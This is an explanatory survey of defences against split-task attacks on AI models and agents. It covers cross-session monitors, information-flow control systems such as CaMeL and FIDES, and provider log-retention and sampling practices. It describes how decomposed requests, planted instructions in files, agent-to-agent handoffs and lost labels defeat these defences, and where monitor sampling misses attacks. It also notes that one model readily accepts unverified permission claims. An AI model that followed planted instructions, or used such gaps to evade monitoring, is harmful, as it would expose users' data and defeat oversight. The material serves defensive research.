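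Six people with full access to the system's workings also spent two months attacking it. They found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers tightened the rules on what each cluster keeps. The system also unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try similar versions of it across sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

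### Harmless users who need the same pieces

These results depend heavily on which harmless requests the researchers included. Most people who use a programming agent ask for nothing that resembles a step in a cyberattack, so a monitor can clear their requests without detecting how the steps of an attack fit together. Harmless requests are harder to distinguish from an attack when they ask for exactly what the attacker needs.

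*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, whose lead author also led the work on TwinGate, tested those cases directly with its 11,393 matching harmless requests. It allowed a defence to block at most 1% of them and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within these limits. One failed even though it had an exact list of which request supplied which piece, so better understanding of the requests would not have solved the problem. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. The researchers also ran an adapted version of TwinGate under these conditions and adapted the clustering design of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues.

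The two sets of results are compatible. TwinGate and the clustering monitor can separate most attacks from most ordinary traffic, but the newer test shows that they can't separate an attacker from an honest user who wants the same thing. How much this matters to a provider depends on how many such users there are. If one harmless request in a thousand asks for a piece that an attack would also need, blocking a fifth of those requests affects only one harmless request in 5,000. A provider might accept that, but the same security testers and chemists would be blocked repeatedly, and the overall false-positive rate would barely reflect it.

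The paper identifies one favourable situation, in which honest users keep returning through accounts that the provider recognises and attackers arrive through new ones. The provider can then be stricter with new accounts and still treat most people well. This works only while attackers can't try again. In one experiment, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, and one who learned from which requests were blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time. Making new accounts harder to get would therefore help, both by keeping a new account a useful sign of an attacker and by limiting the number of attempts.

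An agent's tool use can also provide evidence that two accounts are connected. Similar requests may come from strangers, but if one account's agent saves a file and the other's agent opens it, the provider has good reason to examine the two accounts' activity together.

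## System designs that track data from tool to tool

Unlike a monitor, information-flow control doesn't have to guess what a request is for. Every piece of data carries a provenance label recording where it came from and who may receive it, and a fixed rule determines which labelled data may reach which tool. Dorothy Denning, who co-wrote *The Tracker* on statistical databases, published a mathematical model of this approach in 1976, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places current agent designs in the same tradition.

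Ordinary access control is cruder because it decides only whether an agent may use a tool at all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares it to a gate for this reason. The payroll clerk needs both the salary database and the mail tool for work, so access control would allow both and put no limit on what data moves between them.

### The basic rule

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. The system labels data when the agent reads it, passes the labels on to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks them before each tool call. A label has two parts: confidentiality, which can be a list of permitted readers, and integrity, which records whether the source is trusted. If an agent combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result:

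readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In Microsoft's example, an agent working for Alex has read one email that Alex shares with Priya and another that Alex shares with Marco. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own authority. Integrity works similarly, in that one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for tool calls. The first guards against leaks by letting a tool send data only to people on the data's list of readers. The second guards against prompt injection by allowing a call with real consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it.

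The first rule is enough for the payroll case. Suppose only payroll staff may read the salary records, and only they can open the shared folder.

| Day | What the agent does | Permitted readers | Who would receive the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Copies the records to the folder | Payroll staff | Payroll staff | Allow |
| Tuesday | Condenses the file to one page | Payroll staff | Nobody new | Allow |
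| Wednesday | Mails the page | Payroll staff | An outside address | Stop |

The rule stops the email even though every step looks like office work. The rule would have stopped the task on Monday if the whole firm had been able to open the folder. If the firm lists its outside accountant as a permitted reader, the accountant's monthly email goes through, so the rule can distinguish two cases that look identical to a monitor.

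The rule works even on fragments that carry no information by themselves, like those in the XOR example. Anything the agent computes from the secret bit inherits the secret's label, including the second part, so the rule blocks that part.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step of the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

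A planted instruction can therefore change a value or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. This holds only where the tracking works. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. For instance, CaMeL retries after a failed attempt, but the retry loop runs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

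FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. When a tool returns data that would restrict the agent's later actions, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. FIDES formally guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning that protected data can't flow directly to anyone not allowed to see it. An observer could still infer something about the data by seeing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against such indirect flows too restrictive to be practical.

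### What the protection costs

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The FIDES paper measured how many of these tasks GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Same agent with flow rules | FIDES with flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
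| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers counted 152 planted instructions that succeeded against the undefended agent and none that succeeded against either agent with flow rules. FIDES recovered some of the tasks that the rules had blocked, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules doubled to 16 points with o1, a stronger model. But with GPT-4o it still could not do about two fifths of the work that an undefended agent could do.

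Reported completion rates for CaMeL vary widely and mean little without knowing which model and policies were used. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a rate of 77%. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%), while the paper's own competing design completed 59. In the banking setting, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of runs with its data policies off and 37.5% with them on.

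Better models should reduce part of this loss in task completion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of CaMeL agents on industrial tasks with the data policies off. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These models are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

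The number of tasks lost to the policies may not shrink in the same way. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tried. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule that prevents untrusted text from influencing a payment has to block these tasks, however capable the model is.

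RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, permits exceptions that the model must write into its program before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of the 48 runs. Attackers succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs they attacked, both times by replacing a file of payment instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. The system's label tracking has a machine-checked proof, but the proof doesn't cover whether a bill is genuine.

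These designs do not always reduce task success. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its data-flow rules raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% and lowered attack success by 23.7%, though the rules also blocked some safe actions. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than lighter defences. Planning everything in advance also gets harder when an agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that such plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo.

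### How labels get lost

Summarising a text doesn't remove its label if the software attaches the label to whatever the model produces. A system that looks for copied wording is easier to defeat, because a paraphrase may share no phrase with the original. Labels are mostly lost where data leaves the part of the system that tracks labels.

Labels can be lost when one agent passes data to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent had job applicants' details summarised from a database that contained a planted instruction, then asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator handled the summary as untrusted data but included it in its request. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted and also mailed the details to an outsider, even though both agents ran CaMeL correctly. The remedy is to send instructions and data separately,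 with the labels attached to the data. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels.

The payroll case depends on a label surviving from Monday to Wednesday. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) shows that FIDES loses track of data that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in another. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, saves the labels with the stored content. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system that does the same, and that blocks actions as well as tracing them. On AgentDojo tasks spread over several requests, switching on SPA's flow rules cut completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Attack success fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks in that test.

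A file's access permissions can sometimes replace a lost label. If Tuesday's session takes the list of permitted readers from the shared folder's permissions, the salaries are still limited to payroll staff. But according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the released version of FIDES treats that tool's data as trusted and public by default. A single unlabelled file reader would be enough to leak the salaries.

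### Labels that spread too far

The opposite failure is *label creep*, in which everything an agent makes from sensitive data is also labelled sensitive. After a few hours' work, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through teams of agents, without using language models. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to whoever needed it and when one agent held all the sensitive tools, but they still spread even in the ideal layout.

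A system can drop labels from results that didn't depend on the sensitive input. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs a model actually used, and with one small model it removed half of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9%. The system then relies on a fairly good guess instead of a fixed rule.

The other remedy is *declassification*, a deliberate exception that releases some protected information, such as a department's average salary. A FIDES policy can accept a yes-or-no answer about protected data because the answer carries at most one bit. But twenty such answers are enough to pick out one salary from a million possible values, which brings back the problem of split tasks. A system that permits these exceptions therefore has to count them across sessions, as the audit-based databases of the 1970s and 1980s did.

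### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide who may read what and which tools need trusted input. To add a new tool server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels through the tool, and write or choose a policy for the tool. *APPA* (2026) reduces this work by letting developers add labels gradually, while some tools are still unannotated.

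Incomplete or coarse policies let some attacks through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested 609 combinations of task and attack, and 18 attacks succeeded despite its rules. Four succeeded because a policy was missing. In the other 14, the attack used the same type of action as the user's real task, so a rule about types of action could not tell them apart.

This work may help explain why use of these systems is still limited. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026 and marks it as experimental. GitHub's command-line agent also has experimental support, but users must switch it on and it covers only some tools. GitHub's server for agents can label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as private, and GitHub's automated workflows enforce similar rules.

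### Users who may move the data, and harm that moves none

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat the user as trusted. For FIDES, this can undo the protection in the payroll example. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool lets a message go to people outside the list of readers as long as no untrusted data influenced the call, since the user presumably intended it. Under that policy, the clerk's email would go out. The stricter rule stops it, but some versions ask the user to approve violations, and a clerk who wants to leak the salaries will agree. The approval request has to go to someone responsible for the data.

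A determined clerk can get around the rule in other ways. By default, FIDES labels whatever the user types as trusted and public, so salary figures that the clerk copies by hand into a new session carry no restriction. *Agent libOS* (2026) also acknowledges that such a system can't control what a recipient does after delivery. An authorised reader could pass the page on outside the system.

Flow rules don't help when the harm comes from knowledge the model already has. If a user splits a question about a dangerous pathogen into ten harmless-looking ones, the answers come from the model's training and no protected record moves. The same is true of most of the work on the Yemeni group's missile software. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers ran the agents, so they would have chosen the labels and policies. The victims could have enforced flow rules on their data in their own systems, but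 Anthropic could not have done so for them.

### Dividing the work with a monitor

Flow control is suited to split tasks in which protected data must travel from a known source to someone who isn't allowed to have it. If the labels stay with the data, it doesn't matter how many sessions or accounts the data passes through. The medium doesn't matter either, because a scan of the salary page can carry the same label as the text. Flow control also covers planted instructions scattered over several documents, because it treats every document as untrusted, whatever the document contains.

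These systems still need a monitor to deal with dangerous knowledge, fraud built from public information, and insiders who misuse access that the policy allows. If the fragments of a task go to different companies, flow control can protect only data whose labels all those companies respect.

Labels could also help the monitor. In the payroll case, Wednesday's log would include the facts that the page came from the salary database on Monday, that only payroll staff may read it, and that the recipient is not one of them. Microsoft's framework already records labels and policy decisions for each call. A shared label would help a monitor link separate sessions.

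NeuroTaint reads an agent's logs after a run and traces which outside material influenced which action, including material that the agent paraphrased or stored for days. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves, its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block risky actions before they happen and restricts some harmless flows on purpose. NeuroTaint doesn't decide whether a flow is harmful. It passes the traced path to a person or a stronger model to investigate why, for example, salary data went to a particular address.

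*Agent libOS* combines the two methods more cautiously. Its classifier can block an action or send it for review, but can't approve one that the flow rules forbid, so an attacker who gets a false story past the classifier still can't get the data out.

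## What AI companies disclose about watching accounts

An AI company can connect the payroll clerk's Monday and Wednesday sessions only if it still has a record of Monday's. In 2026, the leading AI companies and their business customers argued publicly about how long to keep such records and who may read them.

### Thirty days of records

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days when customers connect their own software to its models. The logs can contain prompts, answers and the results of its safety classifiers. Approved business customers can instead choose *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the text after the model answers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems that work with this option have assessed each interaction separately, which makes them stateless monitors.

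Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, giving an example of what such monitors miss. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in another ask about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as espionage and extortion campaigns, or attempts to find a prompt that works by sending hundreds of slight variations. According to a passage Axios quotes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company expected the change to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it "essential".

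The rule applies to a list of "covered models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 joined the list in November 2026. Other Claude models keep their earlier terms, so approved businesses can still use them with zero retention. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are not on the list. But many of those attackers used ordinary accounts, whose conversations Anthropic stores anyway, so the models' exemption probably made little difference in most cases.

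Thirty days is long enough for the payroll clerk example, but some real projects last longer. The Russian drone software described earlier may have been in development for three and a half months before Anthropic stopped it. If someone sends one fragment every ten days, a 30-day store never holds more than three or four of them at once. Both companies can keep flagged material for longer, but this helps only if a fragment looked suspicious enough to flag. A provider could also keep brief notes on an account after deleting the conversations, though these would raise their own privacy problems.

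### Records that the customer holds

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered similar compromises, in which software still looks for patterns across conversations but their staff don't read the conversations.

OpenAI previewed *Private Safety Processing* in August 2026. Customers can keep the text on their own systems, or OpenAI can store it with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related interactions. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can act on this information but can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

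Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and keys, and sends its flags directly to the customer. More than 100 businesses helped develop the system.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can investigate a flag |
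|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for business software | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI and outside reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero retention alone | Not kept | Customer, from its own records |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's systems | Customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No human reviewers unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, if flagged | OpenAI |
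| Anthropic, default for covered models | Anthropic or a cloud provider, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, temporary zero retention | Not kept | Customer, from its own records |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Customer |

OpenAI reserves the right to move a customer from zero retention to *Safety Retention* for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest businesses but would also warn any customer acting dishonestly.

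Anthropic still requires 30 days of data retention by default, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Until the new system is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their traffic. But during this transition, Anthropic has no stored text from those organisations to search for the slow, scattered attacks that motivated the retention rule.

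Sending flags to the customer works well when a thief has stolen the customer's key, because the customer knows its own staff and systems and has good reason to stop the thief. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, who can then learn from the flag what the monitor noticed. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should make such cases rare. OpenAI's design handles them better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can restrict the account.

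Neither announcement states whether the software can compare different customers' records. This matters for attacks like the French-speaking hacktivist's, which used keys stolen from several customers. If the software examines each customer's store separately, it can only join pieces of an attack that are in the same store. Anthropic describes the need to connect data "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one organisation.

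### Who reads a flagged conversation

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot access data that the company stores itself. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for specific reasons, such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI uses outside firms to help review flagged content and lets them keep samples only during the review.

Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but its business customers wanted their own staff to check the flags. Banks and law firms, for example, have strict rules on who may see certain documents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to find people to deal with the alerts. A large bank can do that, but a small firm may let alerts pile up, so that no one acts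 on a flag even when it correctly joins three sessions.

Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals. The 3% figure doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because some people don't appeal and Anthropic decides the appeals itself. It also covers bans of every kind, so it is little help in estimating how often the company wrongly connects innocent conversations.

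In 2024, before these schemes, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude reads conversations and people see only the results. Claude summarises the conversations, groups the summaries by similarity and describes each group without private details. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules. Clio leaves out very small groups to protect privacy, so it is better suited to finding a network than one person making six requests.

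### What a sample misses

The most detailed figures on coverage concern Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use. This monitoring is mainly meant to catch agents that misbehave on their own, but it involves the same problem of deciding how much to read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, sets out the sampling rates given in the company's report. One monitor reads all outputs that include extended reasoning from the most common agent software. A second reads both prompts and outputs, but covers only 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls from common programming agents and 0.2% of certain other traffic. It also reads anything the first monitor flags.

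Sampling sessions at random is particularly weak against split tasks. A monitor that read a random 25% of sessions would have a 25% chance of reading a harmful session that stood alone, but only a 1.6% chance of reading all three of the payroll clerk's sessions. If it read 0.2% of sessions, it would read all three about once in 125 million such cases. If it instead read every session from a random 25% of accounts, it would have a 25% chance of reading all three, for the same amount of reading on average.

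OpenAI and Anthropic are less clear about how they sample their customers' traffic. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A fragment that looks harmless is kept only if it falls in the sample. If the sample were a random 10% of requests, OpenAI would keep two or more pieces of an unflagged six-part task only 11% of the time. It could avoid much of this problem by sampling whole accounts.

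A second monitoring stage can also discard parts of a split task. In Anthropic's internal system, this stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 runs a week by hand. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. A provider that monitors customers' accounts in two stages faces the same choice between overloading its reviewers and discarding real evidence.

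Keeping records also lets a company check its own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally ran all traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged.

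Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it was able to have Claude Sonnet 5 read them afterwards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence against blatant misuse by contractors but weaker evidence against split tasks. Claude was checking for harmful biological content, which a harmless-looking fragment doesn't contain. Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short, but splitting a task across sessions would produce short conversations too.

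### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A monitor could also use the model's internal activity. Anthropic has published a method, natural language autoencoders, that turns this activity into readable text. Such a monitor could help when a model recognises danger but doesn't mention it, like the small vision models that ranked scenes correctly and then gave no warning. It could also supplement monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that this reasoning became measurably harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

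It would help much less with a task split across sessions. On Wednesday, the payroll agent's internal activity can reflect the page, the address and whatever the agent infers from them, but not Monday's session, which the agent can't access. So a translation of that activity would still have to go to a monitor that keeps records.

### Checking who the customer is

Attackers often got help by falsely claiming to be security testers, and newer models aren't necessarily harder to fool. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it can't verify. A company can rely less on the model's judgment by checking customers before giving them access.

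The leading companies now limit access to some of their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, while Fable has the same underlying models with more safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. Before the launch, OpenAI said that advanced security work would initially be open only to a group of testers, and later to others through its Daybreak Blue programme. Google puts the most cyber-capable configurations of Gemini 3.8 Flash in a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group.

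These programmes make it harder to open a new account for every fragment of a split task, and they let honest specialists work without repeatedly triggering a monitor. The experiments on linking requests suggest that the second benefit is important, because a security tester and an attacker may ask for exactly the same pieces.

Access tiers work less well when a fragment of a harmful task needs no special access. In biology, for example, Anthropic uses a classifier to detect risky requests to Fable 5 and send them to the less capable Opus 5. A request that looks like ordinary coursework may not trigger the classifier, and Fable 5 would then answer it in full. Anthropic would still have to notice that the same person has asked for the other parts.

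Unauthorized people can also gain access through an approved account. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that gave access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Identity checks therefore work best alongside a record of how each account is normally used. Anthropic has caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys only by comparing many requests over time.

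### Work that crosses company boundaries

An AI company may know its customer but not the person behind a request. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and presented the answers as its own model's. A monitor that sees requests forwarded this way could mistake several strangers for one suspect, or fail to recognise one person whose requests arrive by several routes.

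An agent's tools create a similar gap. OpenAI warns that when its models send data to an outside service, that service's own retention policy applies. One company may therefore have the request while another has the result, and the two companies may delete their records at different times.

Companies can warn each other, as when a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find a campaign in Kenya. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A warning is most useful when it includes something the recipient can search for, such as an email address or a distinctive instruction file. A company that sees only a flag's category and severity has less to pass on, although it still knows which customer the flag concerns.

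Anthropic also works with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test its models. The tests can reveal weaknesses before attackers find them, but they don't connect one user's activity at several companies. Routinely connecting that activity would require a shared identifier or a common database of suspicious conversations. Either would intrude on users' privacy much more than one company's 30-day log, and a mistaken flag could lock someone out of several services.

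None of these arrangements cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines, because no provider has an account to review. Account monitoring is therefore most valuable where closed models can do things that freely available models can't, and this advantage shrinks as open models improve.

### The privacy objection

The case for linking conversations is strong when no single one contains enough evidence. Anthropic makes this argument, and the experiments on split tasks support it.

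The objection is that nearly all the stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Someone may ask about a medical problem one day, a dispute with an employer on another and a relative's will on a third. Together these conversations reveal far more than any one does alone, which is the aggregation problem that worried the designers of government databases. A monitor can also draw a false connection, so that a nurse who asks about lethal doses and, two weeks later, about inheritance law could look like a poisoner.

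Stored text can also reach people outside the company. Anthropic handles requests for data from governments and law enforcement agencies, and any stored data can leak. Deleting text after 30 days limits how much can be handed over or stolen. Keeping it on the customer's systems limits what the AI company can reveal, though governments and thieves may still try to get it from the customer.

OpenAI keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention, because the law requires it to report such material. Privacy rules do not always forbid storage, either. Healthcare customers with the appropriate contract can use certain OpenAI services for patients' information even when OpenAI retains the data.

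The compromises of 2026 mainly benefit businesses. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans before the 30-day rule. The security reason for this difference is that anyone can open a consumer account, and companies usually know much less about who is behind it. But consumers have less bargaining power, and a private person's conversations can be at least as sensitive as a firm's.

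A reasonable policy would link conversations only to look for serious harms, delete unflagged text on a fixed date and require a person to check any flag before a lasting ban. Anthropic already does part of this for the text it stores. Users would also need to know how often the system catches split tasks and how often it flags innocent people. The announcements of Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards include neither figure, so customers cannot judge from them how much security they would get in return for the monitoring.
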